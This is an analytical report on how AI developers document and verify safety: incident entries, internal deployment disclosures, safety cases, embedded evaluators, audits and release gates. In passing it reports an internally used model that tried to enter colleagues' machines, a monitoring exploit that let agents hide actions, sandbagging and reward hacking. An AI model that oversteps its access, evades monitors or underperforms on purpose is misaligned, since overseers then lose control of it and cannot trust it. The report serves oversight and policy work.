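Real use sometimes exposes problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kinds of task a model does in deployment and how long it works on them. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions.

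Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. Its account of the retest is uneven, but the best part describes actions the safeguards missed. In one case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and looked for it on the same employee's other running machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this to be low severity, but the account has enough detail for readers to disagree if they think attempts to enter colleagues' machines are more serious.

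The summary of the results is harder to use. OpenAI wrote that it had replayed "a small set" of cases and that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before. Readers can't calculate a detection rate from those phrases. The company also already knew about these cases when it built the safeguards, so success with them doesn't show how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

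An incident entry should also record who noticed the problem. If the developer's own monitoring detected it within minutes, the incident is some evidence that the monitoring works. The Hugging Face break-in was evidence of the opposite, since OpenAI learned of it from the victim.

Internal deployment needs its own entry because a model can do harm before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 disclosures about internal deployment, covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as conducting AI research, producing training data or maintaining critical infrastructure. This includes models that the public can also use, so a developer couldn't leave out a released coding model that helps to train the next one.

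Charnock and colleagues would give four of the disclosures priority, because they think these offer the most benefit for the least burden and risk:

- what worrying behaviour the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ, in broad terms, from those of public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

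The share of changes that experts review is probably the most informative item. A developer can describe its safeguards at length without revealing much, but if it states that experts review 5 percent of changes, readers can see how much it relies on its models. The developer would need to explain the figure, since 5 percent could be fine if it included every important change.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the system card, which would probably leave out internal work unrelated to the model being released. A report could be short if little had changed.

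Anthropic's publications about Claude Mythos Preview, which Charnock and colleagues cite, show why detail matters. Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before making the model widely available internally, so readers can debate whether one day is long enough. It also wrote that the model was "widely used internally" late in its development, but readers can't tell from that phrase alone what the model did or who checked its work.

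One weakness of the proposal, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that outsiders can't easily check a report about systems they can't see. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against the developer. That may be true of plain lies, but it is less reassuring about problems the developer never looked for. Charnock and colleagues also note that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

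### Outside assessments and missing tests

An outside assessment is useful only if readers know what the assessors could see. "METR evaluated the model" could mean a few days with a chat window or months with the training data. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This description gives the time, the target and the result, so readers can tell that the assessment covered only part of the monitoring system.

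The agreements OpenAI made with four evaluators in November 2026 are fairly specific. Apollo Research is to have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will assess four claims:

- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's controls;
- strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke such behaviour;
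- models have not tried it during internal use;
- monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's reports will also list questions it couldn't assess, and system cards should do the same. ITPro reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to see what they miss. The first round concentrates on alignment and safeguards, however, so a favourable result wouldn't be evidence about biological weapons. A developer that cites an assessment should state which of its claims the assessors examined and which version of the model they had.

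Developers would perhaps most like to leave out the list of tests they didn't run, though it would be the easiest item to write. For each missing test, the developer should explain why it didn't run it, what other evidence it used and whether it plans to run the test later. Readers also need the threat models, because they have to know which dangers the developer considered to spot a missing test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier AI, partly because a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect it to. Some gaps will therefore be honest oversights. A developer that ran out of time should say so, because readers would see the company differently if the cause were a scientific difficulty.

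### Joining the evidence into a safety case

The last item is the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision to release. STREAM requires an overall conclusion about risk that cites specific evidence, and it also gives credit for disclosures that developers rarely have a commercial reason to make. The report should state what finding would prove the conclusion wrong, how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notable disagreed. If the model went on sale a day after the final results came in, readers may doubt that the results could have affected the decision.

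A safety case organises this reasoning by dividing a main claim into smaller claims, each backed by evidence, and explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* both limit the conclusion to a particular context. A case for a model on its developer's own servers therefore doesn't cover releasing the model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

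Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four categories of argument. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and another is that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. Heron's developer can't make the first argument about biological weapons, because it never ran the test, so it has to make the second. A short version might look like this:

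**Main claim:** Heron, used through its developer's website, is very unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon.

- **Claim 1:** The safeguards block useful answers. *Evidence:* ten specialists spent 300 hours on attacks, and about 1 in 100 of their attempts got through.
- **Claim 2:** The developer detects people who get through. *Evidence:* monitoring caught 48 of 50 staged attempts.
- **Claim 3:** Nobody outside the company can use Heron without the safeguards. *Evidence:* an outside review of how the company protects the model weights.

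**Argument:** A novice would have to beat the safeguards and the monitoring together, or steal the model.

The developer can multiply the two failure rates only if the safeguards and the monitoring fail independently. In that case, if 1 attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards and the monitoring misses 1 in 25, only 1 attempt in 2,500 should escape both. But an attacker who writes in a code that the safeguards can't read will probably confuse the monitoring too, and then the real figure could be close to 1 in 100. A critic can find this weakness because the safety case puts the two claims side by side, whereas a system card might report the same results 40 pages apart.

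The missing test still matters, even though the control argument doesn't need it. Without the test, nobody knows how much harm Heron could do if the controls failed, so nobody can tell whether 1 in 100 is tolerable.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI wants developers to make this kind of argument well before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers can't fully predict.

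The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check alignment training for reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and repair the flawed exercises that permit it. To test containment, they would repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, they would set a deadline for staff to respond to urgent alerts, and a run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time.

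The rules about people may be more important. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜 describes a dissent report in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to verify the case. If someone later found a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company would immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

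IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that those leading a training run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training another model, so that they can undo its effects.

A single veto is a strong check on paper, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and may find it hard to use when a delay would cost the company a lot of money. The guidelines are also an incomplete basis for release decisions, because they cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements were slowing its releases.

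### When the results don't support the conclusion

Critics of system cards often accept the published results and object to what the developer concludes from them. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports in which readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody has properly attacked. A developer that concludes from such a score that its model is safe has chosen the most convenient of these explanations. The conclusion may still be right, and the developer may have better unpublished evidence, but the public file doesn't establish that the model is safe.

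Developers have good reason to keep some of the missing evidence secret, since a detailed biology test could help the people it is meant to guard against. But their best answer is that even a fully published set of tests couldn't fully support a claim of safety. OpenAI argues that a fixed set of tests can't predict everything a model will do. Developers should therefore combine tests with close monitoring after deployment and be ready to suspend the model or return to an earlier version. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports this.

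Monitoring works well for mistakes that a company can catch and reverse. It doesn't work for a model whose weights are already public, or for a user who has already copied instructions for a weapon. A company that relies on monitoring is claiming that it will notice dangerous behavior in time and be able to stop it, rather than that its model won't behave dangerously. The file then needs evidence for that claim, such as how many staged failures the monitors caught, how long detection took and how quickly staff could shut the model down.

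## What to make public, who checks it and when to publish

A complete evidence file contains material that could help someone build a weapon, break into the developer's systems or copy its products. No developer will publish all of this material, and some of it should stay private. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust that the withheld material supports the conclusions. They can take less on trust if they know what was withheld and someone outside the company has read it.

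### What a developer may withhold

Hazardous details are the easiest to justify withholding. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model, correctly explains a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Publishing that explanation in a system card would help a terrorist as much as getting it from the model. But the developer can still publish the number of questions, their general subject, how they were scored and how well human experts did. Specialists outside the company should read the actual questions to check that they are hard enough for the score to be meaningful.

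It makes sense for a developer to withhold security details, such as unrepaired flaws in a monitoring system or the exact wording of a jailbreak, until it repairs the flaw, so the redaction should have an end date. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits hadn't verified the repairs. A good public report would disclose the severity of such a flaw immediately, and how to exploit it after an outsider had confirmed the fix.

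Trade secrets are the category most open to abuse, because almost anything in the file has some commercial value. Customers would learn a lot from the fact that Heron lied to testers in 4 percent of runs, and rivals would learn little, so the developer shouldn't be able to call that figure a trade secret. The developer has a better claim to keep Heron's training recipe secret, but it can usually still publish the part its safety argument depends on. For example, it can disclose that it removed virology papers from the training data without listing everything it left in.

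SB 53 already requires developers to describe what kind of material they removed and why. Readers also need to know who has seen the full text and whether those people think it supports the conclusion. For the biology section of Heron's file, a notice might look like this:

> *Removed: 40 test questions and Heron's answers (six pages). Reason: they describe steps in growing a dangerous virus. Full text read by: two virologists who don't work for us. Their view: the questions are hard enough to support our conclusion, but they cover only one family of viruses.*

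The notice tells readers about the test's main weakness without revealing anything dangerous. If the developer had blacked out six pages and marked them "sensitive", it would have hidden the weakness as well as the virus.

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators contain redaction clauses of this kind, which vary a lot. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. After the 2026 review of the monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a few file names or many of the findings.

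The terms that Apollo Research accepted in November 2026 are better. As quoted by thezvi, they let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That rule will be hard to enforce, since the same paragraph can be both confidential and embarrassing. Apollo also has the right to explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, which is probably more useful. If Apollo writes that readers can't check a reassuring result because OpenAI removed the transcripts, the result will reassure fewer people, so OpenAI has a reason to remove less.

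Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that the team skipped a test, Apollo must find a record of the omission or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

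Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much broader restriction. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, controls the content of its report, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

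### Who can check the full text

Four kinds of checker could read what the public can't:

| Checker | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Potentially everything | Weak, because the developer employs them | The developer decides |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on who pays, who picks the team and who controls future access | Often their own report, subject to redactions |
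| Auditors | Records and procedures, under a contract or a law | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Depends on the contract or law |
| Government institutes | Voluntary agreements, unless a law gives them more | No sales at stake, but exposed to politics | The government decides, within any agreement |

A developer's own staff know where a model's weak spots are and can quickly repeat a doubtful test, but they work for a company that wants to launch the model. For o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any tracked category. The group may well have been right, but its members had this conflict of interest.

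Some industries deal with this conflict by giving certain employees the job of checking the others. Few AI developers have promised to do so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it has promised, but outsiders can't rely on that.

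Government institutes don't lose revenue when a launch is late, and they are a natural choice to review hazardous details. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. However, an institute that tests by invitation has to consider whether the company will invite it again, and much of this testing stays confidential.

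### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to work mostly with nearly finished models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, offensive cybersecurity and laboratory planning. But a test shortly before launch can't reveal what a model did during months of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that evaluators can't check by questioning the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

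Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company and can see some of what employees see. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access.

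The terms followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research is to investigate whether models work covertly against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning among the material it will receive. Apollo can also question intermediate versions of models.
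- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, still depended on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may read the raw reasoning of a handful of models.
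- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. The company's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a release file shouldn't count it as an outside opinion on whether they are safe.

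The other three agreements also fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

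OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has a point about standards, and companies have good reason to worry that outsiders will take secrets to a rival. But in October METR had said that an evaluator of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

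By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI understood the assessment to cover only part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered OpenAI's largest training run, its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff. He added that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

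Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If that happens, anyone who decides on a release should treat the four claims as untested, and shouldn't count the four months that six capable people spent on site as partial confirmation.

Transluce's terms suggest a way to avoid such arguments. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every embedded evaluator could do this with little effort, and readers would then know whether a finding is vague because the question is difficult or because the evaluator was denied access.

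Evaluators also need enough time, because full access to transcripts is of little use if they can read only a small fraction of them. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

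### Money, selection and fear

An evaluator can have excellent access and still depend on the company it examines. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce will get better access in 2027, so a harsh report could put that access at risk.

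Evaluators may find it hard to keep refusing payment from developers if every developer needs them for every model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for their work in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If all developers contributed to a shared fund and someone else paid the evaluators from it, evaluators would have less reason to favour any one developer. Each developer would still control evaluators' access, however.

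Employees must also feel able to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and pointed to the contracts it was about to sign with assessors. Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate to tell Apollo about a skipped test. An evaluator can't easily detect such silence, and approved lists of interviewees make the problem worse.

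### Auditors and audit laws

An evaluator usually studies a model or its safeguards, while an auditor checks whether the company's account of its own work is true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes robustness assessments, which apply independent methods, from confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the results support the conclusions. For Heron, an evaluator might run a new biology test. An auditor might ask for the dates on the earlier test and find that the company chose its threshold after seeing the score.

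thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers the auditor's main question, which is whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This matters for the White House accord of September 2026. According to CNBC, the voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". With the word "or", a company can invite an evaluator to study a single training run and never let anyone audit its conduct. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

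Even with full access, auditors would have as much trouble with vague promises as the enforcers of state laws would. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pauses in development.

State legislators have also taken up auditing, in Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety measures, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm.

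The approach of the original SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it could lead certifiers to compete for clients by being lenient. A register like the one in AB 1405 would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it wouldn't ensure that auditors could see the relevant records. A law that requires audits should therefore settle who picks the auditor, which records the company must hand over and who receives the full report. If the developer controls all three, it can choose a lenient firm, show it only favorable documents and keep the report private.

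Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer could address this by stating in the release file what each assessor recommended and how the developer responded. For instance, METR made 17 recommendations when it reviewed the gpt-oss-120b experiments. A list of OpenAI's responses to all 17 would let readers see which ones it had rejected and judge its reasons.

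### Release day or a regular schedule

A developer can publish its evidence before a release, with it, within a fixed period afterwards, or on set dates regardless of releases. California's law ties publication to release, and the EU's Code lets developers send part of the report to the regulator slightly late. The natural choice is to publish everything with the release, because companies already write system cards then and readers look for them.

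There are two good objections to that choice. The first is that it produces rushed work. A launch involves hundreds of people, a marketing date and a rival with a similar product, so staff will finish any document that holds it up on time, whether or not the document is good. Each new requirement also takes safety researchers away from other work in the busiest weeks. Outside testers feel the same pressure. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* reported that METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with the earlier o1. METR added that testing capabilities before deployment was not enough by itself to manage risk.

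The second objection is that release is the wrong moment. By then the company may have used the model for months, and someone could already have stolen it. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A rule tied to release may lead companies and regulators to look for danger only at that point. A company that finds the paperwork burdensome could also postpone the launch and keep using the model internally, where the public sees less.

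A regular schedule, such as a quarterly report, avoids both problems. Staff can write at a steadier pace, and the report covers whatever models the company has in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment during development and after deployment, which means that much of the evidence comes before or after release day.

But periodic reports work only if progress between them is slow enough. If a model enters use the day after a report, any judgment of its safety has to rely on evidence about its predecessors until the next one. This is reasonable if the new model is only slightly more capable and the company's safeguards have some margin, so that they are strong enough for any model it is likely to train in the next several months. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the margin will shrink and the reports will have to come more often.

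People who use a model, or whom it could harm, should also be able to see the evidence before they are exposed. A hospital that has to choose a model in June can't use a report published in July. Researchers who spot a flaw before launch can still persuade the company to wait, but after launch they have to ask it to withdraw a product that people have paid for. If the company has released the weights, nobody can recall them.

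Developers can also miss a deadline more easily when no release depends on it. Journalists will ask for a missing system card within hours of a launch, but perhaps only a few specialists will notice if a quarterly report is a week late, and the company will lose nothing by delaying it another week. Supporters of regular reports need to address this problem, because a rushed document is still better than one that never appears.

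### Heron's four months inside the company

Suppose that Heron's developer starts to use it internally on 1 February and launches it on 1 June. The public would see the evidence at different times under each rule:

| Rule | First safety evidence about Heron | Results for the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | 4 May | 4 May |
| With the release | 1 June | 1 June |
| Within 30 days after release | By 1 July | By 1 July |
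| At the end of each quarter | 31 March | 30 June |

If the developer publishes only at release, Heron can write code, run experiments and help train its successor for 120 days before outsiders read anything about its safety. Publishing four weeks earlier helps future customers and gives critics time to object, but Heron will still have been in use inside the company for 92 days. The 30-day grace period allows a less rushed report, but its timing is the worst of the three for everyone outside the company.

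The quarterly report brings the first evidence forward to day 58, when the developer can describe two months of real work, including what the monitors caught. But it works badly at launch, because the March report covers an early version of Heron and the next one appears 29 days after customers get the final version. If the last weeks of training made Heron less honest, customers would be the first to find out.

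Heron needs both rules because they protect different people. The quarterly report matters most to people whom internal use could harm, such as the owners of other computer systems, while the release report matters most to people who will use the product.

### A short release report and a fuller periodic one

A developer can split the evidence between a release report and periodic reports. The release report should contain whatever could change someone's decision to use the model or to oppose its launch. For Heron, that means the version tested, the main results and thresholds, the safeguards, the tests not run and the reasons for release. It should also list changes since the last periodic report. Ten pages might be enough, so staff would have less to write in the busiest weeks.

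The periodic report would contain material that takes longer to analyse or has little to do with any one launch. It would cover internal use, monitoring, incidents, detailed test methods, the assessors' findings and the responses to their recommendations. Heron's developer would publish its first evidence on 31 March, the results for the released version on 1 June and the fuller analysis on 30 June.

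This design needs some safeguards of its own:

- A company that starts to use a much more capable model internally should publish a short notice within 30 days. For Heron, that would be 3 March. It needn't reveal the product's name or launch date.
- A company with an overdue periodic report shouldn't release another model until it has published it. This gives the quarterly deadline some of the force of a launch date.
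- A company that plans to publish a model's weights should publish the full evidence first, because a later report couldn't undo the release.

The split tempts developers to move bad news into the later report. A developer could put a reassuring average in the release report on 1 June and the alarming details in a 200-page document on 30 June. An outside assessor could prevent this by reading both drafts and checking that the short report leaves out nothing that would change its conclusion.

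Anthropic's practice is already close to this design, with system cards at release and risk reports every three to six months, but it could still leave Heron's internal use unreported until launch. Suppose Anthropic published a risk report on 15 January and the next one six months later. Heron's internal use and its launch would both fall between the two reports. The policy's 30-day rule for internal models would apply only if Anthropic determined that Heron posed certain risks well beyond those it had already analysed. If it judged Heron a moderate improvement, the public might learn nothing about the model until the system card on 1 June. That judgement could be correct, but nobody outside Anthropic could have questioned it during the four months when it mattered. A fixed three-month interval would mostly close this gap, and Anthropic could still withhold the model's name, as it did with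 "Model 2" in August.

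## What AI release gates do when evidence is missing

Even a developer that publishes on time can reach a launch date with a test missing or a result it can't explain. For most frontier models, someone at the developer then has to decide whether to wait, release the model anyway or choose something in between. The United States and China also run their own release gates.

### Who decides at OpenAI

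OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's release gate in some detail, but the rules may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting them as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests in each area it tracks, such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It decides in advance which scores to treat as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous threshold. Staff submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group also assesses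 the safeguards, using a Safeguards Report that should cover how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the evidence.

If test scores don't show whether a model is dangerous, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts. If it doubts the safeguards, it can request more tests of them, or recommend extra safeguards or different release conditions. For models that may deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI suggests that testers either find a way to bring out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it.

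The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Under the framework, he can decide without the group's advice, so that the group can't block a release by failing to reach a view. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decision, and the board can reverse it.

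Suppose Heron, the imaginary model with no biology test, belonged to OpenAI. If OpenAI had skipped the automated biology questions, it would have broken its own rule to run them on every covered model. But if only the trial with novices were missing, the group could either ask for it or recommend release because Heron's automated scores were below the warning level. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a trial that delayed the launch by months would probably need a strong justification.

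In November 2026 OpenAI described how its requirements change as a model moves from research to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the checks at each stage:

| Stage | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research, in closed environments | Containment and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, including replays of employees' coding tasks; filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons |
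| Internal deployment | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Wider safety tests, automated attacks and a review of alerts from internal use; outside tests for the most capable models |
| External deployment | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious users | None, but OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards |

The Safety Advisory Group doesn't necessarily take part in the safety reviews between stages. OpenAI wrote only that the group "may" review these decisions.

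### When nobody has measured the danger

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The company's policy calls for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of tests, so Heron's missing trial wouldn't break a rule by itself. It would matter only if those two people thought the argument was too weak without it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company reduces that risk. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. In version 3.0, which METR quotes, one level covers models that make people with low to medium resources more likely to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model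 that has reached a level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate.

Under thresholds of this kind, a developer has to add safeguards or make a stronger case only after it finds a dangerous capability. A missing test can therefore spare the developer that work, unless the people deciding on the release assume that an unresolved danger is real.

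Some developers could keep training a model even after clearly finding it too dangerous to release. In METR's comparison, Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development.

### Astra: assuming the danger is real

OpenAI made the cautious assumption about its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes the definition. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

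OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra without waiting for proof that the model fell short of the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI hadn't yet classified the model as Critical. The evidence was only days old and came from preliminary tests and outside experts. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements and planned to move development into isolated environments with restricted network access. It also had monitors read Astra's chain of thought and alert security staff to risky actions.

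Further tests settled the question after 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on some projects if the tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, but assuming that Astra was safe would have meant giving a model with Critical capabilities too much freedom for those same weeks.

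Anthropic had faced a similar doubt in February and made the opposite choice, judging that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Both companies disclosed their uncertainty. If OpenAI's choice was wrong, it would mainly have delayed the company's own schedule, while a mistake by Anthropic could also have harmed other people.

### Releasing the model but not all of its abilities

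After the Critical finding, OpenAI had a model that many people wanted and that some could use to attack well-protected systems. Sam Altman had already said that he wanted Astra generally available and that keeping powerful models for a chosen few wasn't a good strategy. OpenAI compromised by releasing Astra widely but limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

The company runs a programme called Daybreak for this purpose. According to 日本時事新聞, it gives stronger cyber capabilities to security professionals and researchers who pass vetting. A similar programme, Rosalind, covers the life sciences. Anthropic had also limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a selected group.

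By September OpenAI had strong evidence of what Astra could do, but not that everyone could safely have the same access. It could avoid needing that evidence by choosing the users, which the Preparedness Framework calls trust-based access. The safety argument then depends on the users as well as the model, including whether OpenAI verifies their identities and whether someone it has banned can return under another name. OpenAI can widen access as it learns more, and it lists gradual deployment to larger groups, with monitoring for abuse, as one way to test the argument.

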